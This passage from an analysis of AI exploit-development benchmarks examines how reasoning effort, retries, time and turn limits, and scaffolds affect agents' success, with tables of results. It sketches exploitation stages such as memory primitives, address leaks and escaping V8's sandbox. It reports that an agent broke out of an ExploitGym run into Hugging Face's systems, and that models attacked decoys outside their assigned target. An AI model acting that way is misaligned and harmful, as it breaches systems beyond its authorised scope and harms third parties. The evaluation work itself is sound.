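| Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $14.90 | 1.3 hours | 131 |
| Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38.34 | 5.8 hours | 503 |

GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 were almost equally good at triggering flaws, but GPT-5.6 completed more than three times as many exploits. Each GPT-5.6 attempt cost nearly twice as much, but its cost per exploit was lower, at about $141 compared with $248 for Opus 5. Kimi K3 cost the most, took the longest and made the most tool calls, but completed no exploits.

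Some of the tasks may be impossible. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 together exploited 22, and agents in ExploitGym, which were given source code and a triggering input, exploited nine more of the same flaws. At least 31 tasks are therefore probably exploitable. On the 22 tasks exploited in CyberBinGym, Opus 5 stopped at a crash on 13 and Kimi K3 on 17, so impossible tasks don't explain those failures.

GPT-5.6's success varied widely with the type of flaw. It succeeded on eight of the 15 tasks in which the program follows an invalid pointer, but only four of the 40 in which it reads or writes outside the intended area of memory. It also succeeded on 27.5% of the tasks rated most complex, compared with 15% of the others. Wijayadi and colleagues suggest that larger programs may give an attacker more options after the first crash, but caution that the groups are too small to establish this.

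### Reasoning off and at maximum

For the reasoning test, GPT-5.6 had both copies of the program and made one attempt per task at each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Flaws triggered, of 20 | Exploits, of 20 | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | $2.33 | 22 minutes |
| Maximum | 18 | 5 | $31.42 | 2 hours 25 minutes |

The effect on triggering flaws is hard to attribute to chance. Wijayadi and colleagues report only totals, not the result for each task, but the totals limit what those results could be. In the case least favourable to reasoning, 14 tasks went better with it and two without it. If the setting made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

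The evidence on exploits is weaker. The two runs differed on five tasks, all in favour of reasoning. If the setting made no difference, each of the five would be like a coin toss, and all five would fall the same way with probability

p = 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625

This p-value just misses the conventional threshold of 0.05. With five differing tasks, it can't be any smaller, however large the true effect. A sixth exploit would have lowered it to 0.031.

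The usual error bars would make the result look more certain than it is. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that the standard formula is unreliable on small benchmarks. If a model fails every task, the formula gives an error bar of zero width, which implies that the true success rate is certain to be 0%. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For a model that produces no exploits in 20 tasks, that interval runs from 0% to 16%, and for one that produces five, it runs from 11% to 47%.

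The test does not establish whether reasoning helped the model turn triggered flaws into exploits or only helped it find and trigger them. In a separate set of 60 attempts, GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw 41 times and completed seven exploits, or about one for every six triggers. If the model without reasoning had turned triggers into exploits at the same rate, its six triggers would still have produced no exploits about a third of the time.

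The two settings are also the lowest and highest of the six effort levels listed in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, where medium is the default. OpenAI recommends "none" for tasks such as voice and classification, where speed is critical and neither reasoning nor long chains of tool calls would help. Exploitation is nearly the opposite kind of task. The test therefore shows how a model performs without any reasoning, but not whether maximum effort beats medium, which is closer to the choice users face. The newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, don't accept "none", so researchers can't repeat the test on them.

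The effort setting also changed more than how long the model thought before each action. The maximum-effort attempts lasted more than six times as long, so the model may also have run more experiments. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 can, by default, also draw on its reasoning from earlier turns. If the Codex scaffold kept that default, the model at maximum effort had a record of why it had tried each thing, which the model without reasoning lacked. Either difference could help in a long exploit, and the test can't separate their effects from those of better thinking at each step.

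### Whether the maximum-effort run was lucky

In the test of repeated attempts, GPT-5.6 tried each of 20 tasks three times and produced seven exploits in 60 attempts, a success rate of 11.7%. That is two or three exploits per run of 20 tasks, compared with five in the maximum-effort run of the reasoning test.

Wijayadi and colleagues say they used the same maximum-effort run for the reasoning test and for a test of how much the patched copy helps, but they don't say whether it was also one of the three repeated runs. If it was, the other two runs produced only two exploits in 40 attempts, and the reasoning test happened to use by far the best of the three.

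The totals make it look unlikely that the maximum-effort run was one of the three attempts, though. Across those attempts, GPT-5.6 triggered 18 of the 20 flaws at least once and exploited five. The maximum-effort run alone has the same totals, so if it was one of the three, it must have succeeded on every task that any of them solved. If three runs were equally good, one of them would include all the triggers found by the other two only about 0.5% of the time.

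Perhaps the run was separate and the matching totals are a coincidence. Alternatively, the 18 and the five may be totals for three attempts, in which case the reasoning test compared three attempts with one. The costs make the second explanation less likely, since the repeated attempts averaged $35.53 each and the maximum-effort run averaged $31.42.

Whichever is right, five exploits was more than GPT-5.6 would typically have solved. If its chance on every task had been 11.7%, it would have solved five or more about 8% of the time. A more typical result would have been two or three exploits against none, which would give p = 0.5 or 0.25, very weak evidence. The result for triggering flaws is more robust, because the average over the repeated attempts, 68.3%, is still more than twice the 30% without reasoning.

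If that run was lucky, it would also make the patched copy look more useful than it is. With only the vulnerable copy, GPT-5.6 triggered 11 flaws and exploited two, compared with 18 and five when it also had the patched copy. Another comparison in the paper suggests how much single runs can vary. GPT-5.6 exploited 12 of 50 tasks without a description of the flaw and 10 of the same 50 with one. A description might occasionally mislead the model, but the difference seems more likely to be noise.

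### Thirteen cheap runs for the price of one

The reasoning test kept the tasks and the model the same but did not hold spending constant. One attempt at maximum effort cost as much as about 13 without reasoning. Wijayadi and colleagues ran only one attempt per task without reasoning, so the test doesn't show whether one maximum-effort attempt beats 13 attempts without reasoning on the same budget.

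Failing all 20 tasks once doesn't show that the cheap setting is useless. If the model without reasoning had a 2% chance on each task, it would fail all 20 about 67% of the time. Yet with 13 attempts per task, its expected success rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.02)^13 ≈ 23%

That is close to the 25% from the maximum-effort run. A success chance of about 1% per lower-effort attempt would be enough to match GPT-5.6's 11.7% average over the repeated attempts.

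This calculation gives the highest possible success rate for repeated low-compute attempts, because it assumes that every task has the same 2% chance of being solved per attempt. If the same average came from two tasks with a 20% chance each and 18 with none, 13 attempts would solve only about 9% of the tasks. The true chance could also be zero, because a model that triggers fewer than a third of the flaws and has no deliberate way of building on a crash may never complete a long exploit by accident.

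The same uncertainty applies to triggering flaws, where the cheap setting does much better on a single attempt. If each attempt had a 30% chance of triggering any given flaw, seven attempts would trigger about 92% of the flaws for $16 per task, half the price of one attempt at maximum effort. If the model instead triggered the same six flaws every time and never the others, its success rate would stay at 30% with any number of attempts.

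Thirteen attempts without reasoning at each of the 20 tasks would cost about $606, slightly less than the $628 for the single run at maximum effort, and could show which approach solves more tasks for similar money. Until someone runs this experiment, the reasoning test shows only that a single attempt at maximum effort does much better than a single attempt without reasoning. It doesn't establish that maximum effort is the better way to spend $31 on each task.

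### Three attempts per task

The repeated attempts show more clearly what extra tries add when the model does reason. Wijayadi and colleagues report the results as pass@k, and their costs include attempts made after a success. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the cost per additional task solved by the extra attempt.

| Attempts per task | Flaws triggered | Exploits | Average cost per task | Cost per additional task exploited |
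|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% | 11.7% | $35.53 | $305 |
| 2 | 83.3% | 20.0% | $71.06 | $426 |
| 3 | 90.0% | 25.0% | $106.59 | $711 |

Retrying more than doubled the exploit rate, so a single failure is weak evidence that a task is beyond GPT-5.6. But each attempt added fewer successes than the one before, and each new success cost more than twice as much on the third attempt as on the first.

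If all 20 tasks had the same 11.7% chance of success per attempt, three attempts would have solved about 31% of them, not 25%. The percentages imply that GPT-5.6 exploited two tasks twice, three once, and the other 15 never. A second success on the same task doesn't raise the score, so its seven successes counted as only five solved tasks. Unequal odds across tasks would produce a shortfall like this, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed.

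The shortfall is only about one task, though, which on its own is weak evidence that the tasks differ in difficulty. If seven successes fell at random among the 60 attempts, they would land on five or fewer tasks about 12% of the time. The large differences between types of flaw are stronger evidence, as is a larger shortfall on another benchmark. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which tests the analysis of compiled programs but not their exploitation. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 55.9% of the challenges in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had the same chance of solving every challenge, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in a single attempt, so on that benchmark switching to the better model raised the success rate more than three retries did.

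Three attempts per task are also too few to predict the results of ten. If GPT-5.6 had an 11.7% chance of solving each CyberBinGym task on every attempt, ten attempts would solve about 71% of the tasks. If it could never solve the 15 tasks it failed, ten attempts would solve at most 25%. The true figure is probably between these two, but the data rule out little of that range.

A model that fails a task many times may still be able to solve it. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a study of how language models search for answers, selected reasoning problems that a model had answered wrongly in all 128 attempts. The same model solved about 19.5% of these problems when given another 128 attempts at each. At $35.53 per attempt, 128 attempts at one CyberBinGym task would cost about $4,500, so few evaluators will check exploitation tasks this thoroughly.

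The variation between attempts also affects another of the paper's main results, on how defences change the model's success. In the main test, Wijayadi and colleagues used programs without the full set of standard protections. They then rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, adding stack canaries, randomised code addresses and other defences, and ran the model again. It triggered 15 of the flaws but completed only two exploits.

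The defences don't account for all of the other 18 failures. The 20 tasks were chosen because an attempt at each had succeeded, and GPT-5.6 often failed to repeat its successes. In the repeated attempts, when one attempt at a task had succeeded, each of the others succeeded only about 29% of the time, a very rough figure based on just seven successes. At that rate, running the 20 tasks again without extra protection would have produced about six exploits, so the defences may have reduced the number from six to two. Wijayadi and colleagues acknowledge that the drop from 20 to two partly reflects variation in the agent's search and some failures to deliver the attack to the server. Individual records do show defences stopping attacks. In one, an overflow that GPT-5.6 had exploited in the main test set off the canary check, and the model found no way around it.

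### Successful and failed attempts

The records of the attempts give some idea of how the agents succeeded and failed. Wijayadi and colleagues describe selected cases and don't count how often each pattern occurred, so it's unclear which pattern was typical.

In a task from Apache Arrow, a library for handling data, all three agents produced the same kind of crash, but only GPT-5.6 turned it into a useful primitive. It kept changing the input until the program wrote data where it should not, then worked out which part of the program would later use that data. Opus 5 found a related flaw but concluded that the flaw only let it read memory. Kimi K3 corrupted memory but found nothing useful to overwrite.

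Opus 5 did something similar in GnuPG. The flaw at first seemed only to let an attacker read memory the program had already released. Opus 5 traced what the program later did with that memory and found that the flaw also allowed writes, which was enough to take control.

Other attempts failed because the agent held on to an idea that the evidence had already ruled out. In Poppler, Kimi K3 investigated font-handling code even though it had concluded that an ordinary PDF would never trigger the behaviour it was studying. GPT-5.6 found a different flaw in the same program and exploited it. Kimi K3 also spent 10.7 hours and $56.30 on wrong theories in a task from the compression tool Zstandard, and never triggered the flaw. When given a description that pointed it to the right part of the program, it completed the exploit in about 2.6 hours for $9.39.

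In four of its 20 successes, GPT-5.6 judged that the most obvious lead, the flaw fixed by the update, was too weak to exploit and looked for another flaw in the same program. This count comes from an audit in which GPT-5.6 itself read and labelled the records, so the model was partly judging its own work. The audit covered only successful runs, so it doesn't show how often the model dropped a good lead and then failed.

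Wijayadi and colleagues describe only one pair of GPT-5.6 attempts with and without reasoning in detail, on a task from software for a wireless network protocol. At maximum effort, the model found a field whose length the program failed to check, confirmed that the flaw could corrupt memory, and built an exploit. Without reasoning, it resorted to broad random testing, sending altered inputs to other parts of the program and watching for differences. It never reached the vulnerable code and finally submitted an input it had not checked. Some of its tool calls had also timed out, so the lack of reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

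Random testing can be part of careful work. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 also used a fuzzer, a tool that automatically generates altered inputs, on 34 of the 100 main tasks. It usually studied the program first, then used the fuzzer to find an input that would trigger a flaw it already suspected. It exploited six of those 34 tasks (18%) and 14 of the other 66 (21%), so fuzzing made little visible difference. However, the model may have used the fuzzer on harder tasks, which would hide any benefit.

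In a separate study, *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 on 28 pwn challenges from contests held after the models' training data ended. Each model had up to three one-hour attempts. Opus 4.6 solved 11 challenges and GPT-5.3 solved 16. Two experienced exploit developers then read the records of the failed runs and marked the last stage each run had completed.

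| Stage reached in at least one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6, of 28 | GPT-5.3, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| Triggered it | 26 | 26 |
| Leaked a memory address | 15 | 18 |
| Built a primitive | 12 | 19 |
| Captured the flag | 11 | 16 |

As in CyberBinGym, the agents could nearly always cause a crash. Success dropped sharply at the next step, where they needed a leaked address to get past randomisation. Fujiwara and colleagues found that the agents often skipped this step and tried to go straight from the flaw to full control, then had to redesign the exploit when it crashed. In another case, Opus 4.6's own trigger had silently damaged the program's memory records. The model didn't recognise the cause and kept retrying the same failing approach.

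Fujiwara and colleagues also retried the unsolved challenges in two ways. Doubling the time limit to two hours raised the number solved from 11 to 16 for Opus 4.6 and from 16 to 23 for GPT-5.3. They reran only the failures, so part of this gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the extra time. For eight of the hardest challenges, they instead gave each agent the records of its own failed attempts, and the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%. At a constant 2%, an agent would need about 15 independent attempts for a 26% chance of at least one success. The sample is small, but the result suggests that CyberBinGym's three independent attempts may understate what GPT-5.6 could do with retries that build on earlier failures.

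## ExploitGym and ExploitBench: longer runs on real software flaws

CyberBinGym's tests of reasoning and retries covered only 20 tasks each. Two larger benchmarks from May 2026 show what agents do with more time. ExploitGym (Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 898 flaws, with a limit of two hours per attempt. ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with a limit of 300 turns per attempt.

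### Two hours to turn a crash into an exploit

Developers have since fixed all 898 flaws in ExploitGym. Of these, 520 are in ordinary user programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 are in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

The agent gets the source code, the description of the flaw and the input that triggers it. It has to retrieve the flag from a copy of the program on another machine. Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task, with the standard memory defences off. When they switched the defences back on for the solved tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120.

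The table counts only exploits that used the flaw the agent was given. The last two columns are averages over all 898 tasks.

| Model | User programs exploited, of 520 | All targets exploited, of 898 | Minutes per attempt | Model calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 157 | 102 | 289 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 120 | 70 | 375 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 54 | 104 | 444 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 15 | 67 | 286 |
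| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 12 | 76 | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 54 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 118 | 246 |

On the user programs, success rates ranged from 21% for Mythos Preview to under 1% for Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1. Run time and number of calls don't explain the ranking. GPT-5.4 ran for about as long as Mythos Preview and made 50% more calls, but exploited about a third as many user programs. GLM-5.1 used almost the full two hours on average and exploited four programs.

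Agents also captured many flags by exploiting flaws other than the one they were given. Counting those, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, a much smaller gap than when only the given flaw counted. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw near the original one. Less often, it decided that the original was unexploitable and searched the program for another.

Models from different companies were not tested and judged in exactly the same way. Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes the prompts as identical for all models. Claude was also the only judge of whether the Anthropic runs had used the intended flaw, while the other runs had two judges from different companies. In a check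 against human experts on 58 runs, Claude made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit of an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits shouldn't have counted, far too few to change the ranking.

### Six hours instead of two

GPT-5.5 reached the two-hour time limit on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues therefore tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with a six-hour limit, but cost kept them from testing the other models. They report results for user programs, V8 and the kernel together, so the test doesn't show how much the extra time helped on user programs alone.

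Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 exploits within 30 minutes and gained almost nothing in the remaining five and a half hours. Mythos Preview added exploits quickly during the first hour and was still adding them well past the second hour, with no clear plateau. AISI had found a similar difference between older and newer models when it raised token budgets.

The paper's overlap figures give a rough idea of how much the longer runs added. The seven models together solved 190 tasks in two-hour runs and 239 when the six-hour runs are included, so the longer runs solved 49 tasks that no model had solved in two hours. Opus 4.6 solved only about 15 tasks in the six-hour runs, so Mythos Preview must have solved at least about 34 of the 49.

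Some of those 49 may not have needed more than two hours. If the six-hour runs were fresh attempts, Mythos Preview may have solved some tasks early the second time through better luck. The part of its curve beyond two hours is better evidence that the extra time helped, because those successes came late in a single attempt.

Wang and colleagues didn't compare one six-hour attempt at each task with three separate two-hour attempts, which would have taken the same total time. Their test therefore shows that Mythos Preview could make use of a longer attempt, but not that a longer attempt was the best use of the time.

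### Stopping with time left

Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging the flaw unexploitable, and a longer limit can't help in those runs. Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, although luck may account for part of this small gap.

Opus 4.7 usually stopped before the time when its successes tended to come. It averaged 22 minutes and 102 model calls on successful attempts, but only 14 minutes and 54 calls across all attempts. Opus 4.6, by contrast, averaged about 18 minutes on successful attempts and 67 minutes across all attempts.

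Quitting early saved money. An average attempt cost $3.40 with Opus 4.7 and $21.76 with Opus 4.6. The expected cost per exploit was about $436 with Opus 4.7 and $1,303 with Opus 4.6. An attacker with a fixed budget and plenty of targets might therefore prefer Opus 4.7 despite its lower score.

GPT-5.5 also seems to have left much of its time unused. It captured a flag on 23% of tasks and timed out on 36%, so about 41% ended before the time limit without a flag. Its average running time implies that these attempts lasted 20 to 50 minutes on average. GPT-5.5 may have been right to stop on some of them, since some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

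Agents that don't give up can also attack systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym without the models' usual safeguards. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), an agent trying to solve the benchmark exploited an unknown flaw in a software download server, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI later built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding decoys outside the assigned target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's later launch post for Astra gives 48% for Sol. Evaluators who allow very long runs therefore have to check how an agent obtained each flag, because an agent that gets the flag through the surrounding test system has not exploited the program.

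### What a second model adds

Together, the models solved 239 tasks, or 27% of the benchmark. That is about 50% more than Mythos Preview's 157, the best result from a single two-hour run. Wang and colleagues suggest that different models use different strategies and that running several would solve more tasks than any one model.

The two best models solved many of the same tasks. In the two-hour runs, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, and GPT-5.5 also solved 91 of those. If each model's successes had been spread randomly across all the tasks, only about 21 would have overlapped, so many of the same tasks were evidently easier for both models. Together, the two models solved 186 tasks, 18% more than Mythos Preview alone.

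It's unclear how much of that gain comes from using a different model. A second attempt by Mythos Preview would also have solved some new tasks, but each model had only one two-hour attempt. On CyberBinGym, a second attempt by GPT-5.6 brought a much larger relative gain, about 70%, though from a lower starting rate and on few tasks. To show that adding a second model helps more than rerunning the same one, researchers would have to compare one attempt by each of two models with two attempts by the better model.

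Later results also show that the May agents missed many exploitable flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra alone solved 42.4% of ExploitGym. Even on the slightly smaller version of the benchmark in use by July, that is about 368 tasks, at least 129 more than all the May runs solved combined.

### Why ExploitBench counts turns

ExploitBench covers fewer flaws but measures how far an agent gets with each one. Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 steps, grouped into five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, building primitives inside V8's sandbox, extending them to memory outside it, and running the agent's own code. The sandbox is a defence that confines JavaScript objects to one region of memory. Software checks each step, using random values so that an agent can't pass by copying an address from an earlier run.

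The agent receives the source code and the patch that fixed the flaw, but no input that triggers the flaw. All of V8's standard defences stay on. The agent can submit as many scripts as it likes and keeps credit for every step it has demonstrated.

Each run ends after 300 turns, each a round of thinking followed by a tool call. Lee and Brumley chose this limit because a spending cap would penalise expensive models, and a time limit would penalise models whose providers responded slowly that day. As an example, they note that the number of model calls per task varied roughly eightfold under ExploitGym's two-hour limit.

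Most of that eightfold range comes from early stopping, though. Opus 4.7 made the fewest calls because it usually quit after a few minutes. In calls per minute, the fastest model in ExploitGym was only about 2.6 times as fast as the slowest. That difference can still matter near the time limit, but it distorts the comparison much less than an eightfold difference would.

A turn cap is also biased, because it favors models that do more in each turn. Tokens per turn varied about threefold across models, so a model that reasons longer before each action gets more inference compute under the same cap. The prompt encourages models to make several tool calls at once, which lets some fit more work into a turn.

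Which model is more efficient can depend on whether efficiency is measured in turns or dollars. On the same WebAssembly flaw, Mythos Preview needed a median of 118 turns and $43 to run its own code, while GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's Codex agent, needed 165 turns but only $17.80. (WebAssembly is a compact code format that V8 also runs.)

### Coaching, scaffolds and repeated runs

Lee and Brumley ran every model three times on each flaw with a plain scaffold, then three more times with automatic coaching. The coaching software prompted the model to submit something after 50 turns without a submission, to concentrate on the best result still within reach when a quarter of the turns were left, and to continue if it stopped early. GPT-5.5 also had a third set of runs, in Codex.

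The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each stage in at least one of its three runs.

| Model and set-up | Primitive inside the sandbox | Primitive beyond it | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, plain | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |
| GPT-5.5, plain | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
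| GPT-5.5, Codex | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Opus 4.7, plain | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Opus 4.7, coached | 12 | 1 | 0 | $46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |

Coaching helped GPT-5.5 build more primitives inside the sandbox but not escape it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, partly because about three times as many of its runs ended in technical failures. For Opus 4.7, which had stopped quickly in ExploitGym, coaching raised the cost by half and barely changed the results. Stopping with budget left was probably not what limited Opus 4.7 on these flaws, since coaching it to continue helped so little.

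Mythos Preview exploited two fewer flaws with coaching, but this difference is most likely due to chance. Cheng and colleagues report that it ran its own code by exploiting 21 flaws across the plain and coached runs combined, so it exploited 13 flaws in both sets, five only without coaching and three only with it. Two sets of three plain runs could easily have differed by as much. The Decoder reports that its average score over all the steps rose only from 9.55 to 9.90 out of 16 with coaching. The Decoder also describes the reminders as human hints, but software sends them.

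Repeated runs mattered more. Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws without coaching, typically succeeding in two of three runs on each, so a single run per flaw would have produced around 12 exploits. Doubling the number of runs to six per flaw, half of them coached, raised the total only to 21.

The main benefit of Codex was that each run cost a fifth as much as with the plain scaffold, partly because GPT-5.5 could end the run itself. Codex also increased the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 built a primitive inside the sandbox from 13 to 20, about the same as coaching did. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on only one flaw. This was a small advance, because in the plain scaffold the model had already redirected that program to an address the grader chose, one step short of a full exploit.

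The difference between models was far larger than the effect of any of these changes to the set-up. GPT-5.5 produced one full exploit with Codex, while Mythos Preview produced 18 in the plain scaffold. As with ExploitGym, Anthropic ran its own models. Cheng and colleagues say that the company then sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. Lee and Brumley, by contrast, say that Anthropic was not involved in the measurements.

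### Whether 300 turns were enough

Lee and Brumley argue that the public models failed because of limits in their reasoning, not because they ran out of turns. The models' failed runs ended after widely varying numbers of turns instead of clustering at the 300-turn limit. The coaching results for Opus 4.7 support this view.

Their second argument is weaker. They say each step up the ladder takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, which would make a larger budget nearly useless. But Mythos Preview took 139 turns on average to build its first primitive inside the sandbox and 206 to build its first one outside it. The test also stopped at 300 turns, so it can't measure how long a step would take in runs that needed more turns to reach it.

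The turn cap may well have limited Mythos Preview itself. It reached memory outside the sandbox in 41 of its 123 plain runs, after an average of 206 turns (standard deviation 67). A run one standard deviation slower than average would have had only 27 turns left to finish the exploit. Reaching that point took about two hours and five minutes on average, so ExploitGym's standard time limit would also have cut off many of these runs.

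A later model provides clearer evidence. OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's code execution rate on this version was 5.5%. OpenAI calls that figure an artifact of the 300-turn limit and reports that Sol reached 11.5%, roughly double, at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the same flaws, more than three times Sol's higher figure, while using far fewer output tokens.

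### Later results on both benchmarks

By late 2026, newer models had far surpassed the May results. The table combines figures from OpenAI with Anthropic's own ExploitBench score for Mythos 5.

| Model | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | not included |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 100% |

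An ExploitGym score is the share of flaws exploited. The main ExploitBench leaderboard score is the average share of graded steps completed, according to the research group Epoch AI, so a model can score well on it without producing many full exploits. Opus 5, for example, scored 70% on ExploitBench but ran its own code in only 99 of 410 runs (24%).

Neither column shows how much extra thinking contributed, because OpenAI reports only each model's best score across reasoning-effort settings. It also tested Sol and Astra on ExploitGym without the six-hour limit, but says both models work fast enough that this made little difference, so the limit was apparently no longer a serious constraint for OpenAI's models on these tasks.

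Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 charts ExploitGym results for time budgets of two and six hours, on a version of the benchmark with 869 tasks. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as approaching Mythos 5 within two hours but doesn't say the same of six hours, which suggests Mythos 5 gained more from the extra time.

For ExploitBench, the test in the card isolates the effect of early stopping better than the original coaching test did, because Anthropic used only one kind of reminder, a message to keep trying when the model stopped before using all 300 turns. Over five runs per flaw, Opus 5 completed an average of 9.62 of 16 steps without the reminder and 10.14 with it, so stopping early lowered its average by about half a step.

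Anthropic also raised the benchmark's time limit from five hours to 12 because, at higher reasoning effort, a model could run out of time before it ran out of turns. Lee and Brumley describe turns as the only cap, but the standard software also stopped a run after five hours.

Astra's perfect ExploitBench score is hard to interpret because the flaws and some of the exploits had long been public. OpenAI built the newer 20-flaw version for this reason. The drop from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, because the newer score counts only code execution, which some of the 20 flaws may not allow. During that test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit, which it could not have copied from published solutions.

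## Better planning or more trial and error: comparing the cases

The way an evaluator divides a fixed compute budget should affect results differently depending on whether success comes from better planning or from persistent trial and error. The effect is easier to predict for trial and error, because its extreme form, a solver that learns nothing from its failures, follows a simple formula.

### A solver that never learns

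Suppose every token this solver spends on a task has the same small chance, r, of completing the exploit, whether it is the first token or the fifty-millionth. The chance that t tokens all fail is (1 − r)^t, which is almost exactly e^(−rt) when r is small. The chance of success within t tokens is therefore

S(t) = 1 − e^(−rt)

and the solver needs 1/r tokens on average. If that average is 10 million, the solver has a 63% chance of success within 10 million tokens and an 86% chance within 20 million.

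A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so r differs from task to task. Suppose its values run evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from a for the hardest task to b for the easiest. As many tasks then need an average of 1 to 10 million tokens as need 10 to 100 million. Averaging S(t) over all the tasks gives

S̄(t) = (1/L) ∫ (1 − e^(−rt)) dr/r

where the integral runs from a to b and L = ln(b/a). Differentiating with respect to ln t gives the slope of the curve on a logarithmic budget axis:

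dS̄/d(ln t) = (e^(−at) − e^(−bt)) / L

When the budget is far larger than the easiest tasks need and far smaller than the hardest need, the first exponential is close to 1 and the second is close to 0. The slope is then a constant 1/L, so average success rises in a straight line against log t. Each tenfold increase in the budget brings the same number of additional tasks within reach.

In this example, the easiest task takes 100,000 tokens on average and the hardest takes 1 billion.

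| Token budget | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 million | 31% |
| 10 million | 56% |
| 100 million | 80% |
| 1 billion | 98% |

Log-linear curves therefore don't prove planning. In AISI's illustration of how larger budgets help, success rises by about 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase in budget. A solver that never learned would produce the same slope if the tasks' average token needs spanned 5.6 orders of magnitude. The same caution applies to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which reports log-linear growth with no plateau for seven models attacking two simulated networks.

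The power law that Schaeffer and colleagues derived for independent attempts arises in a similar way. In both cases, the shape of the curve depends on how many very hard tasks the benchmark contains, and we can infer little from it about how the solver works.

Researchers have run into the same problem with time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the chance of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the fitted curves can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of tasks with different constant chances of failure can produce the same curves. Given some assumptions, repeated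 runs of the same task can distinguish between these explanations. On METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence that the chance of failure declines within a task, and some signs that it rises. Zhao studied failure over human time, not success per token, but the same reasoning applies to token budgets.

### Dividing the same budget

Suppose an evaluator splits a budget of B tokens equally among k independent attempts. For the solver that never learns, the chance that they all fail is

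(e^(−rB/k))^k = e^(−rB)

which is also the chance that a single attempt with the whole budget fails. This holds for every value of r, and so for any mixture of tasks. Splitting the budget changes nothing.

If splitting a budget of B tokens into k equal attempts changes the result, the chance of success per token must vary during an attempt. Let H(t) be the sum of those chances up to token t, so that an attempt fails with probability e^(−H(t)). One long attempt beats k short ones if H(B) is greater than k × H(B/k). In that case, the average chance per token is higher over the whole attempt than over its first B/k tokens, which suggests that the model accumulates understanding as it works. If fresh starts do better, the chance per token is lower later in the attempt, which suggests that attempts get stuck.

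The table compares four imaginary solvers with 40 million tokens each. Each search takes 10 million tokens on average.

| Solver | One attempt of 40 million | Four attempts of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Searches blindly from the start | 98% | 98% |
| Reads the program for 5 million tokens, then searches blindly | 97% | 86% |
| Needs two blind searches, one after the other | 91% | 71% |
| Chooses a hopeless approach half the time and never drops it | 49% | 78% |

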